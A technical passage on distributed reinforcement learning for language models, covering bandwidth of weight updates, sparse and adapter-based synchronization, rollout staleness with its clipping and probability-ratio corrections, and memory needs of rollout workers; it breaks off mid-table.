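The simplest way to spread pretraining over several machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and reads a different part of the text. It then computes a gradient, which has one number per weight describing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's errors. The machines average their gradients, and each one applies the average to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

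A gradient has one number per weight, and trainers often store each number in FP32, which takes four bytes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the gradients of a 32-billion-weight model at 128 GB. Every machine has to send and receive at least roughly that much at every step, and none can start the next step until the exchange is over. Over a modest home connection of 100 megabits per second, this would take nearly three hours in each direction.

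### Text up, weights down

A rollout worker sends no gradients. It uploads the tokens it has generated and downloads new weights. INTELLECT-2 provides realistic numbers for an example. Jaghouar and colleagues trained on 4,096 rollouts per round, and the target lengths in the longer of their two main runs averaged 6,000 tokens. (The actual lengths differed.) Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, so a four-byte number is enough to identify it:

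4,096 rollouts × 6,000 tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 98 MB

This is the upload for the whole fleet. With 50 workers, each would upload about 2 MB per round and download 62 GB of weights, over 30,000 times as much.

| Data | Size | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from the whole fleet | 98 MB | 8 seconds |
| Full weights, to each worker | 62 GB | 83 minutes |
| Weights after a hundredfold reduction, to each worker | 620 MB | 50 seconds |
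| Pretraining gradients, to and from each machine | 128 GB | 2.8 hours each way |

So the weights, not the rollouts, are the bottleneck. INTELLECT-2's workers had much faster connections than this and still needed 14 minutes on average to download the weights. Even if all 4,096 rollouts ran to the model's limit of about 32,000 tokens, they would total about 540 MB, less than 1% of one copy of the weights. Data for checking the rollouts also adds little by comparison. One system that Miahi and Belilovsky describe attaches four bytes to each token, which would double the 98 MB upload.

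Reinforcement learning also needs to communicate less often than pretraining. INTELLECT-2's trainer sent out the weights once every eight updates. If separate machines had shared that training by data parallelism, they would have exchanged gradients after every update, which adds up to about a terabyte in each direction for each machine over eight updates.

The trainer's own connection can still be a problem. Sending 62 GB to each of 50 workers means 3.1 TB of traffic per round, so a trainer with many workers needs smaller updates, relays that copy the updates to workers, or both.

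### Why most weights look unchanged

A typical trainer keeps the weights in FP32 but rounds them to BF16 to run the model. The rollout workers receive only the BF16 version. BF16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next (between 1 and 2, for example), so an update that changes a weight by less than about 1/256 of its size usually leaves its BF16 value unchanged.

Updates in reinforcement learning are usually too small to change a weight's BF16 value in one step. Miahi and Belilovsky set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 0.000003. With Adam, the standard method of computing updates, a typical weight moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 to reach the next BF16 value, so it needs around 13 updates in the same direction. The FP32 copy keeps these small changes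 until they add up to a change in the BF16 value.

By this reasoning, a single update is likely to show only in weights smaller than 256 times the learning rate:

256 × 0.000003 ≈ 0.00077

Miahi and Belilovsky examined five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and found that 95–98% of the weights were larger than that. The measured share of unchanged weights was even higher, averaging about 99% over 400 training steps and staying above 98% at every step. One reason is that successive updates often push a weight in opposite directions and cancel out.

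This does not mean that reinforcement learning trains only 1% of the model. About 99% of the gradients were not zero, so nearly every weight was moving a little. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, show how much depends on the number format. They trained a 30-billion-weight model with GRPO and counted the weights that changed between one synchronization and the next:

| Number format | Weights that changed |
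|---|---|
| FP32 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 2.43% |
| BF16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

FP16 uses as many bytes as BF16 but is more precise, so rounding erases fewer of the weight changes. Workers that ran the model in FP32 would need to receive almost every weight at every training step.

The pattern seems to hold for much larger models. Hu and colleagues tested four models with 8 to 671 billion weights, and at least about 98% of the BF16 weights stayed the same from the first synchronization on. In the largest model, this share soon exceeded 99.5%. Ruan and colleagues found that somewhat more weights changed in some models, from 1.12% in Qwen3-4B to 2.56% in Llama3-8B. The usual figure of 99% is therefore a fair average, but the amount of data to send can differ by a factor of two or more between models.

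The changed weights are scattered throughout the model, so the trainer can't skip whole sections of it. This seems to be true even of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. When Hu and colleagues synchronized their 30-billion-weight model ten times, 98% of the expert weight matrices changed every time. A batch contains so many tokens that nearly every expert probably receives some. Ruan and colleagues had expected to send even less data for mixture-of-experts models because they thought a step would update only the experts in use, but they lacked the hardware to test this.

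Pretraining can't benefit much from the same effect because its learning rates are far higher. Ruan and colleagues give a typical value of 0.0001. Multiplying that by 256 gives about 0.026, which is above the median weight in all five models (0.010 to 0.018), so most weights would change visibly at every step. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable at rates above about 0.000005, so the rates that work also leave most weights visibly unchanged. They tested only Adam, though, and warn that the result may not hold for newer optimizers such as Muon.

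A hundredfold reduction looks realistic for INTELLECT-2, although nobody measured it. Its learning rate was 0.0000003, a tenth of the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's main experiments. Even if all eight updates in a round pushed a weight in the same direction, together they would typically move it less than a single update did in those experiments.

### PULSESync: sending only the changes

If only the changed weights are sent, the worker also needs their positions to know which weights to replace. With a four-byte position and a two-byte value, each changed weight takes six bytes. When 1% of the weights change, this reduces the data sent by a factor of 33, compared with 100 if positions weren't needed.

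PULSESync, the method by Miahi and Belilovsky, greatly reduces the space needed to store the positions of changed weights. The trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the previous ones and lists the position and new value of each one that differs. It then sorts the positions and stores the gaps between them. For example, positions 1,000, 1,090 and 1,210 become 1,000, 90 and 120. When one weight in a hundred has changed, the gaps average about 100, and such small numbers need fewer bytes. Finally, the trainer compresses the result with a general-purpose compression program.

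The worker decompresses the update and overwrites the listed weights. The update contains the new values rather than their differences from the old ones, so the worker does no arithmetic and rounding errors can't build up over hundreds of updates. The update also includes a hash, a short code computed from all the weights as they should be afterward. The worker computes the hash of its own weights and downloads a full copy again if the two don't match.

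For a model of 7 billion weights, Miahi and Belilovsky report reducing each weight update from 14 GB to about 140 MB. The reduction averaged 79-fold in their compression benchmark, which used a learning rate of 0.000003. In live runs with a third of that rate, the updates averaged 108 MB, 130 times smaller than the full weights.

The live runs took place on grail, a platform on which anonymous volunteers generate rollouts over the public internet. The trainer was a single Nvidia B200 GPU, and the connections ran at about 400 megabits per second. The team trained one 7-billion-weight model on competition mathematics and another on short programming tasks, with three runs each. The trainer sent out new weights about every six minutes, and every transfer passed the hash check. Accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 50 percentage points for both models. Some of that gain may have come from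 learning the required answer format, which earned part of the reward. Still, these runs show that volunteers' machines can support substantial learning in a small model, which INTELLECT-2's benchmark scores did not show for a larger one.

On grail's connections, a worker that already had the previous weights could update in about 4 seconds, with 2.2 seconds for the download and the rest for unpacking, applying and checking the update. A new worker needed the full 14 GB, which took nearly five minutes to download. Because the trainer published a full copy only every 50 updates, a new worker might also have to download up to 49 later updates, totaling another 5.3 GB.

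This first download matters more for larger models and in open networks, where people come and go. In the 32-billion-weight example, a volunteer with a 100-megabit connection would still wait 83 minutes before generating anything. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work which found that reinforcement learning changed 5–30% of a model's weights. A late joiner who already had the public starting model might need to download only the changed weights, though these would still come to several gigabytes.

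Similar methods are now available in public software. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes one that passes the changes through online storage, as Cursor did for Composer 2. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, this reduced each update from 1.2 GB to 20–35 MB. The saving is smaller than PULSESync's because the files store each position in full. The developers also tried to predict which weights would change from Adam's internal statistics, so that the trainer wouldn't need to keep an old copy for comparison, but this caught only about 30% of the changes. verl and vLLM each document a comparable feature in pages titled *Delta Weight Sync*, and vLLM's is meant for training and rollout generation in separate clusters or data centers.

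### AuroraRL: relays and leases

AuroraRL, the system by Ruan and colleagues for rented machines in several regions, also sends only the changed weights. It records their positions as the gaps between them, using one byte for gaps below 128 and more for longer gaps. For Qwen3-8B, sending only the changed weights with these compact positions reduced an update 79-fold, from about 16 GB to 202 MB. Without the compact positions, the update would have been 414 MB.

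In the main tests, a trainer with two to six H100s in the United States sent weights to four to twelve A100s in Canada. The connection varied between 500 megabits and 1 gigabit per second. A Qwen3-8B update took 4.7 seconds to send over a single connection and 2.9 seconds when AuroraRL split it across several connections in parallel, because a lost packet then delayed only part of the data. The trainer begins sending the first changes while it is still identifying the rest. The workers keep generating with the old weights during the transfer and switch to the new ones between batches.

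When a region has several workers, AuroraRL's trainer sends each update to only one of them, the relay, which forwards it to the others. In a test between Canada and Australia, relays raised tokens processed per second by 4% on one set of problems and 14% on another. AuroraRL's relays are ordinary workers, unlike INTELLECT-2's. Using workers as relays suits rented machines better than strangers' machines, because the relay must connect directly to the other workers in its region.

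Workers can disappear at any time, so AuroraRL leases each prompt to a worker for two to three times the median completion time. If the rollout does not arrive in time, the prompt goes back into the pool for another worker. The trainer accepts a rollout only if it arrives before the lease expires and is labeled with the right version of the weights and a matching hash. In one test, a cloud provider took back one of four workers. Output dropped briefly from about 13,400 tokens per second to 4,700, then recovered to between 11,000 and 12,000 with the remaining three. It returned to its earlier level after a replacement joined.

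AuroraRL ran 1.3–8.9% slower than a hypothetical ideal single data center, while a version that sent the full weights at every step ran 59–90% slower. Ruan and colleagues calculated the ideal speed by taking timings from AuroraRL's own runs and replacing the transfer times with those of very fast links. The comparison therefore measures only the slowdown from moving the weights, and a real cluster might differ in other ways. The sparse updates also reduced the effect of distance. When the team spread four workers over four countries instead of one, AuroraRL lost 14% of its speed, while the version that sent full weights lost 83%.

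Ruan and colleagues calculate that AuroraRL processed 1.21 times as many tokens per dollar as a reserved cluster for the 8-billion-weight model, and 1.59 times as many for the 14-billion-weight one. The second figure is higher partly because providers sell clusters in blocks of eight GPUs. The 14-billion-weight run used the equivalent of 12 H100s, by the paper's conversion, but its price was compared with that of a 16-H100 cluster. Charging for only 12 would reduce the advantage to about 1.2 times. Scattered machines therefore seem to save a modest amount, at least when all of them are rented data-center GPUs.

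### Sending only an adapter

The trainer can also avoid changing the original weights at all. It freezes them and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. In the usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the adapter adds a correction to a weight matrix, and the correction is the product of two much thinner matrices:

new matrix = frozen matrix + B × A

Suppose the frozen matrix has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they have about 164,000 weights, or 0.6% as many as the frozen matrix. If the same proportion held for the whole 62 GB model, the adapter would take up about 390 MB, and a worker could download it in 31 seconds at 100 megabits per second. A rank of 4 would reduce the download time to about 8 seconds.

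At a rank of 16, the saving is thus similar to that of a good sparse update, but the adapter's size is fixed in advance, whatever the learning rate or rounding. An adapter also makes joining easier, because volunteers can download the frozen model from any public site before the run starts, and a late joiner needs only the latest adapter instead of a chain of updates. However, it restricts training, because the correction to each matrix must be low-rank. A higher rank loosens this restriction but makes the adapter larger.

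Adapters fit easily into the training loop. The software tutorial *Reinforcement learning for LLMs with GRPO and LoRA* trains an adapter for one step and returns it to the program that generates the rollouts. Hugging Face's survey *Keep the Tokens Flowing* compares 16 open-source reinforcement learning libraries on seven features, including adapter support.

### Several trainers still have to synchronize

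Sparse updates and adapters let the rollout workers be far away, but they assume that the trainer is in one place. If several distant sites share the training, they have to combine their gradients, as in data-parallel pretraining. Most weights have a nonzero gradient at every step, so leaving out the zeros would do little to reduce the data sent.

DiLoCo, a method first developed for pretraining, lets the sites communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps. The sites then exchange only the total change in each weight, average these changes, and resume from the same updated weights. For a model of 7 billion weights, each exchange takes 30.5 GB per site in FP32.

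Miahi and Belilovsky's PULSELoCo sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 weight. Each site saves the smaller changes and adds them to its next total, so they are sent once they have built up enough. In the test with a 7-billion-weight model, each site sent about 5% of the values, and compression reduced the exchange to 1.77 GB, 17 times less than DiLoCo.

The table shows Miahi and Belilovsky's figures for the connection speed each kind of traffic would need to keep the GPUs busy 90% of the time if the machines compute for 50 seconds between transfers.

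| Traffic for a 7-billion-weight model | Full size | Reduced size | Speed needed at full size | Speed needed at reduced size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer to each rollout worker | 14 GB | 140 MB | 20 Gbit/s | 0.2 Gbit/s |
| Each trainer to the others | 30.5 GB | 1.77 GB | 44 Gbit/s | 2.6 Gbit/s |

A good home connection is fast enough for the rollout worker but not for the trainer. This difference matters more for larger models. If PULSELoCo achieved the same 17-fold reduction with 32 billion weights, each exchange would require sending about 7.5 GB in each direction. At 100 megabits per second, that would take about ten minutes each way, compared with 50 seconds for a rollout worker's update.

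PULSELoCo did not seem to harm learning. Miahi and Belilovsky trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, with four trainers and three runs for each method. PULSELoCo sometimes learned more slowly at first, while the small changes were still building up, but it matched DiLoCo by the end. The four trainers were GPUs in a single machine, so the test measured how well the models learned and how much data a network would have to carry, but not how well the method works with real delays or when trainers drop out.

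Waiting longer between exchanges would reduce traffic further, but reinforcement learning limits the interval. The rollout workers all use the last shared version of the policy, while each trainer's copy moves away from it at every step. The longest intervals Miahi and Belilovsky found stable were eight steps for three of the models and four for the other, much shorter than DiLoCo often uses in pretraining. Longer intervals also make each update sent to the rollout workers larger, because more weights change visibly between shared versions. In these tests, 4–6% of the weights did so, compared with about 1% after a single step.

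## How old a rollout may be and still teach the model

Even a compressed weight update takes time to reach distant workers, and by the time their rollouts come back, the trainer has usually updated the policy again. A rollout's staleness is the number of training steps between the policy that generated it and the trainer's current policy. Decentralized training has to tolerate some staleness, or the machines would spend much of their time waiting for each other. A lag of a few steps did little harm in most tests on small models, but longer lags can ruin a run that seemed to be improving.

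### Waiting for fresh rollouts or using old ones

In synchronous training, the workers and the trainer take turns. The workers generate a batch with the latest weights, then wait while the trainer uses it to update the weights, so every batch starts out fresh. In INTELLECT-2's run with shorter answers, synchronous training would have left the training GPUs idle for 36 minutes of every 58-minute round.

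In one-step asynchronous training, the workers generate the next batch with the weights they already have while the trainer learns from the current one, so each batch is one step old when the trainer uses it. This suits a data center, where new weights arrive almost immediately. Sending them over the internet can take most of a training step, so Jaghouar and colleagues used rollouts that were two steps old. The trainer could work on these older rollouts while the new weights were being sent, so a round took hardly longer than the training itself.

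Staleness figures from different papers are hard to compare because a step can contain several weight updates. INTELLECT-2's trainer made eight per step, so a rollout two steps old was 16 updates behind at the first update of its batch and 23 behind at the last. Song and colleagues' system, ECHO-2, makes two updates per step, and some papers report staleness in single updates. Parts of the same rollout can also differ in age. INTELLECT-3's workers switched to new weights mid-rollout, and Senghaas and colleagues discarded any rollout generated by too many versions of the policy.

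### Correcting for the older policy

The trainer learns from text that its present policy might not write. Suppose the old policy chose a certain word with probability 0.4 at some point in an answer, and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.2. The word appears there twice as often in stale rollouts as it would in fresh ones, so the trainer should give it half the weight. The right weight is the probability ratio:

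ratio = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote the token

GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by this ratio, but limits how much the token can gain from it. For each token, the trainer tries to increase

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. INTELLECT-2 used an ε of 0.2, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. Once the policy has made a good token 1.2 times as likely as before, making it even more likely brings no further benefit, so the token stops affecting the weights.

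This rule doesn't limit large ratios when the advantage is negative. Suppose a token comes from a wrong answer, and the old policy gave it a probability of 0.01 but the current one gives it 0.5. The ratio is 50. With an advantage of −1, the two terms are −50 and −1.2, and the minimum is −50, so clipping has no effect. The original design allows this because large updates away from bad answers seemed desirable. But the token's effect on the weights is proportional to the ratio, so one token can have 50 times its usual effect.

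Jaghouar and colleagues blamed this gap for many of the sudden jumps that made their models collapse, especially the larger ones. They added an upper limit, δ, on the ratio for tokens with negative advantages, and set it to 4. This is two-sided clipping:

| Ratio | Advantage | Ordinary clipping | Two-sided clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | +1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
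| 50 | −1 | −50 | −4 |

Above the limit, the value no longer depends on the policy, so the token no longer contributes to the update. The limit must be well above 1.2, or the trainer could barely correct tokens that the policy has wrongly come to favor. The team reports that training became much more stable.

### Whose probabilities go into the ratio

At the start of each step, INTELLECT-2's trainer recomputed each token's probability with its own weights and used that, rather than the worker's probability, as the denominator of the probability ratio. The ratio therefore started at 1 for every token, however old the rollout was. Clipping limited only the change during the step's eight updates and did not correct for the two steps of lag.

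This choice can make accuracy collapse when the lag is long. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on grade-school mathematics, with one update per batch, so the recomputed ratio was always exactly 1 and clipping never took effect in any of 21 runs. When the workers received new weights only every 96 updates, accuracy rose to 73–74% and then fell to between 10% and 28%. Pan then weighted each token by the trainer's probability divided by the worker's recorded probability, capped at 2. With this correction, the runs ended at 76–79%. With new weights every 64 updates, three uncorrected runs of 100 updates ended at 74–78%, but one of 300 updates peaked at 82% and ended at 72%.

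Recorded probabilities have a drawback too. Workers and trainers normally use different software, which may add numbers in a different order or round them differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the two can assign different probabilities to the same token with the same weights, and sometimes even disagree about which token is most likely. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this effect from the policy's own movement:

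current trainer / worker = (current trainer / trainer with the old weights) × (trainer with the old weights / worker)

If the worker recorded a probability of 0.20, the trainer's software computes 0.19 with the same old weights, and the current policy gives 0.38, the full ratio is 0.38/0.20, or 1.9. The change in the policy contributes a factor of 2, and the difference in software contributes a factor of 0.95.

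Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that rounded weights and old weights need different treatment. They trained a model with 0.6 billion weights on number puzzles for 40 steps. With fresh, matching rollouts, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. They then had the workers run either the current weights rounded to 8-bit FP8 or the original weights throughout training. They tested corrections including the probability ratio and score centering, which removes the part of an update that comes from the mismatch itself instead of from differences between better and worse tokens.

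| Correction | Final accuracy, rounded weights | Final accuracy, stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Probability ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Rounding causes a nearly constant error, which centering can subtract. The error from staleness grows, because a biased update moves the policy further from the workers' copy, which makes the next update more biased. Weighting tokens by the ratio slows this growth only while the weights remain fairly even. If three tokens have a weight of 1 and a fourth has 9, the four carry about as much information as 1.7 equally weighted tokens. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the ratio stopped working at step 11, when this effective number of tokens fell below half the actual number. Li, Zhou and Lan therefore propose sending the workers new parameters whenever the effective number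 falls that low.

Recorded probabilities correct for lag, but they have two drawbacks in an open network. Volunteers with different GPUs and software would probably have different numerical errors, and the trainer would be relying on numbers that strangers reported.

### ECHO-2's capacity rule

ECHO-2 lets its user choose the maximum staleness. To keep the trainer busy, the workers must then finish their rollouts in the time left over after each broadcast, since the rule cautiously assumes that they generate nothing useful during it. If the trainer sends out weights every k steps, each step takes T seconds and uses R rollouts, and each broadcast takes B seconds, the workers need to deliver:

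rollouts per second ≥ kR / (kT − B)

If k = 2, R = 2,048 and T = 60, a broadcast that takes 40 seconds leaves the workers 80 seconds to deliver 4,096 rollouts, or 51 per second. If the broadcast takes 100 seconds, they have 20 seconds and must deliver 205 per second. If it takes 120 seconds, they have no time left, so no number of workers is enough.

Broadcasting less often helps, but it makes the rollouts older. Song and colleagues derive a worst case for the staleness of k + (1 − 1/k) × B/T, with the second term rounded up to a whole number. With the same R and T as before:

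| Steps between broadcasts | Rollouts per second, B = 40 | Maximum staleness | Rollouts per second, B = 100 | Maximum staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 3 | 205 | 3 |
| 3 | 44 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| 5 | 39 | 6 | 51 | 7 |
| 10 | 37 | 11 | 41 | 12 |

The trainer uses 34 rollouts per second whatever the delay, so most of the saving comes from the first few steps of delay. With the slower broadcast, going from two steps to three cuts the rate at which workers must deliver rollouts by more than half, while going from five to ten cuts it by only a fifth. Sending only the changed weights would save more. If B fell from 100 seconds to 1, the workers would need to deliver about 34 rollouts per second even at k = 2.

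Real steps are much longer. With Qwen3-8B, ECHO-2's steps took about 27 minutes, and a broadcast took 24 minutes in one test. At those speeds, workers would need to generate only about 2.2 rollouts per second to supply 2,048 per step. When Song and colleagues varied the number of workers, the trainer's idle time fell almost to zero near the number the rule predicted. Their workers also pass weights to one another in chains. In a test with nine machines, turning off this chaining lengthened the broadcast from 24 to about 31 minutes, and the trainer then waited about two minutes between steps.

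ECHO-2 matched verl's accuracy on AIME 2024 for 33–36% less money. Where verl used eight A100s, ECHO-2 used four for training and rented RTX 5090 gaming cards for the rollouts, at $0.35 an hour each instead of $3.06 for an A100. Compared with Prime Intellect's software, PRIME-RL, ECHO-2 saved only 4.6%, costing $1,826 instead of $1,914 for a 100-step run with QwQ-32B. The whole saving came from replacing ten H100s, which rent for a total of $29 an hour, with 76 RTX 5090s, which rent for $26.60. Song and colleagues point out that they gave PRIME-RL an ideal local network, so the gap might be larger over real internet connections.

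### How much lag small models tolerate

Before training INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues repeated another team's synchronous training of a 1.5-billion-weight model, but with rollouts up to four steps old. The rewards rose just as they had in the synchronous run. This was reassuring because they planned a lag of two steps for INTELLECT-2, though the test used a context of only 2,048 tokens and INTELLECT-2 had 20 times as many weights.

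Song and colleagues tested maximum lags of 3, 4, 6 and 11 steps on Qwen3-8B. Reward and accuracy stayed within roughly 5% of the synchronous run at maximum lags of up to 6 steps, but the run at 11 diverged. With a maximum lag of 3 steps, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 35.8, compared with 35.3 for verl and 19.6 before training.

These limits also depend on the learning rate, because a policy that moves in smaller steps takes longer to leave the workers' copy behind. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion weights with no correction for staleness beyond ordinary GRPO. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between broadcasts, and both models collapsed at the same points:

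| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Collapse at update 32 | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
| 0.0000005 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Doubling the interval roughly halves the highest safe learning rate. If the rate is above this limit, reducing it without going below the limit only delays the collapse. Several runs improved before they failed, so a successful short test is weak evidence of stability. Below the limit, the models seem to stay stable for much longer. With an interval of 32 and rates of 0.00000005 to 0.00000008, the 3-billion-weight model was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

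The exact boundary doesn't apply to every system. INTELLECT-2 trained on rollouts at least 16 updates old, about the average age in the Llama run that collapsed at update 320, and used a learning rate three times higher than that run's. Judging by the Llama results, it should have collapsed, but it produced a working model. Two-sided clipping and a strict limit on the size of each update may have helped.

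Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) suggest in *GAC* that these collapses happen because a trainer using stale rollouts keeps correcting faults it has already corrected. Successive updates then increasingly point the same way, whereas in synchronous training their directions are almost unrelated. Their 1.7-billion-weight model collapsed at about step 220 with a lag of 8, at 150 with a lag of 16 and at 130 with a lag of 32. Their remedy, also called GAC, shrinks the part of an update that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too similar. They report that it matched synchronous training even with long lags.

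The two teams disagree about what determines when collapse happens and how early it can be detected. Xu and colleagues found that longer lags brought collapse sooner, whereas in the Llama runs the timing depended only on the learning rate. Xu and colleagues also saw the updates line up 40 to 70 steps before the collapse, and they treat this as an early warning. Song, Xu and colleagues found that near the boundary of stability the warning came only shortly before the collapse.

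### Choosing which stale rollouts to keep

The simplest protection is to throw old rollouts away, but a rollout's age can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) splits that age into the time spent generating the rollout and the time it then waits for the trainer. A backlog of finished rollouts adds waiting time without speeding up training. A long generation time often just means that the problem was hard, so a strict age limit tends to remove hard problems from the training data.

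Their method, PACE, discards rollouts only when the backlog is too large. It counts the waiting time in full, but counts generation time less if the newer policy would still have written the text with similar probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, at each method's best point within 300 steps:

| Method | Qwen3-8B, one answer per problem | Qwen3-4B, reasoning and running code in turns |
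|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

In a timing test, a synchronous step took 97 seconds, an unfiltered asynchronous step took 26 and a PACE step took 28. PACE recovered the lost accuracy while keeping nearly all of the asynchronous speedup.

A model can stay close to the policy that wrote its rollouts simply by learning little, so closeness does not guarantee a high reward. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compares several corrections on a task that requires many web searches. Models trained with two of them ended equally close to the old policy, but one earned a reward of 0.337 and the other no more than 0.30.

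### Larger models and longer tasks

The evidence from larger models is encouraging but incomplete. ECHO-2's rewards with QwQ-32B stayed close to PRIME-RL's for 100 steps, but both systems used stale rollouts, so we can learn little from the test about how much staleness harms training. INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion weights, improved until the end of its asynchronous run, but there was no synchronous run for comparison. Li, Ling and colleagues compared PACE with synchronous training on a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, and PACE remained competitive over 300 steps.

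The harm from stale rollouts may take more than a few hundred steps to appear. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for 6,000 updates with a lag of about four, and its average score on two AIME tests rose from 21.7 to 33.7. They discard a whole rollout if the policy's probabilities for its tokens have changed too much on average. When they instead masked only the individual tokens whose probabilities had changed too much, training collapsed near update 1,200. With no such filter, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. They also trained a 30-billion-weight model for 1,450 updates at a lag of about eight. At step 800, one version of their method averaged 67.1 with that lag, while GRPO averaged 60.3 with a lag of about one. The method differs from GRPO in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show that staleness was harmless,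 but it does show that a fairly large model can learn well despite it.

In Jaghouar and colleagues' trials, updates grew steadily larger in both 32-billion-weight models they tested, while smaller models stayed stable. Strict limits on update size delayed this growth but didn't prevent it. Staleness may not have been the cause, since the team suspected earlier reinforcement learning in one case and traced another collapse to a software tool.

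Mixture-of-experts models have a further weakness, because a small change in the weights can send a token to different experts, and then quite different parts of the model compute its probability. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes how both staleness and software differences can cause this. One remedy is to record which experts the worker used and make the trainer use the same ones. Another, in *Router Drift Control* (2026), is to drop the responses for which the choice of experts has changed most. The weakness does not always make training fail. Hu, Zhang and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model was still working at update 1,000 whether or not the trainer reused the recorded experts.

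Old rollouts seem to be a bigger problem for long agent tasks. The probability ratio corrects for the old policy's choice of each token, but not for the earlier text, which the old policy also wrote. Hu, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting error that grows with the square of the rollout's length if the average drift per token stays the same. In the worst case, a rollout ten times as long could have a hundred times the error. In the PACE experiments, unfiltered asynchronous training lost about 5 points on single answers and 16 on tasks with several turns. The two tests used different models, so length may not explain the whole difference.

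Corrections also seem to work for agents. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops GRPO's groups, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for the slowest of several attempts at the same task. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes how an AI agent spent ten days reproducing that method's results with models of two sizes. Past a certain staleness, the policy collapsed at both sizes without the correction but remained stable with it.

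Faster networks can remove only part of this staleness. If an agent works on a task for two hours and a training step takes 22 minutes, as it did in INTELLECT-2, the first tokens of the rollout are more than five steps old before the worker uploads anything. A volunteer's slower GPU would make them even older.

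## Which machines have enough memory to produce rollouts

A rollout worker has to keep the whole policy in memory, along with the KV cache of every rollout it is generating. QwQ-32B, the model that INTELLECT-2 started from, fits on a single gaming card only if the card's owner quantizes the weights to about four bits each. It just fits on one 80 GB data-center card. A Mac with a very large memory holds it easily but generates text slowly. The largest open-weight models of 2026 are too big for any one of these machines.

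### Weights, gradients and optimizer state

A worker and a trainer both need the weights in BF16. The weight files on Qwen's *QwQ-32B* download page total 65.6 GB.

The trainer needs much more memory than a machine that only produces rollouts, because it also holds the gradients, an FP32 copy of the weights and the optimizer state, which for Adam is two running averages per weight.

| What the machine holds | Bytes per weight | Size for QwQ-32B | Which machine needs it |
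|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 2 | 66 GB | Worker and trainer |
| Gradients in FP32 | 4 | 131 GB | Trainer |
| FP32 copy of the weights | 4 | 131 GB | Trainer |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 262 GB | Trainer |

The trainer needs 18 bytes per weight, or about 590 GB in total, which is nine times what the worker needs for weights. (Some trainers keep gradients in two bytes instead of four, which lowers the requirement to 16 bytes per weight.) No single GPU holds that much, so Jaghouar and colleagues split the weights, gradients and optimizer state across the GPUs of their training cluster. Song and colleagues trained the same model on eight H100s, which have 640 GB in total.

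### The KV cache

When a model writes a token, each of its layers looks back at all the earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing them, the layer stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token, called a key and a value. It stores one such pair for each of its KV heads, which are parts of the layer that look back separately. The size of the cache is therefore:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

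Qwen lists 64 layers and 8 KV heads for QwQ-32B. The head size is 128, because the model represents each token with 5,120 numbers and divides them among 40 query heads. In BF16, this gives:

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB per token

A rollout of 32,768 tokens, INTELLECT-2's limit, needs about 8.6 GB of KV cache by the time it ends. The model has 40 query heads, and each KV head is shared by five of them. If every query head had its own KV head, the same rollout would need 43 GB.

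A worker holds one copy of the weights however many rollouts it generates, but each rollout needs its own cache. The table shows how much memory is left for caches on several machines, ignoring the few gigabytes that the software and operating system use. The 6,000-token rollouts match the average target length in INTELLECT-2's longer run.

| Machine | Memory | Left after BF16 weights | Rollouts of 6,000 tokens | Rollouts of 32,768 tokens |
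|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | Too small | – | – |
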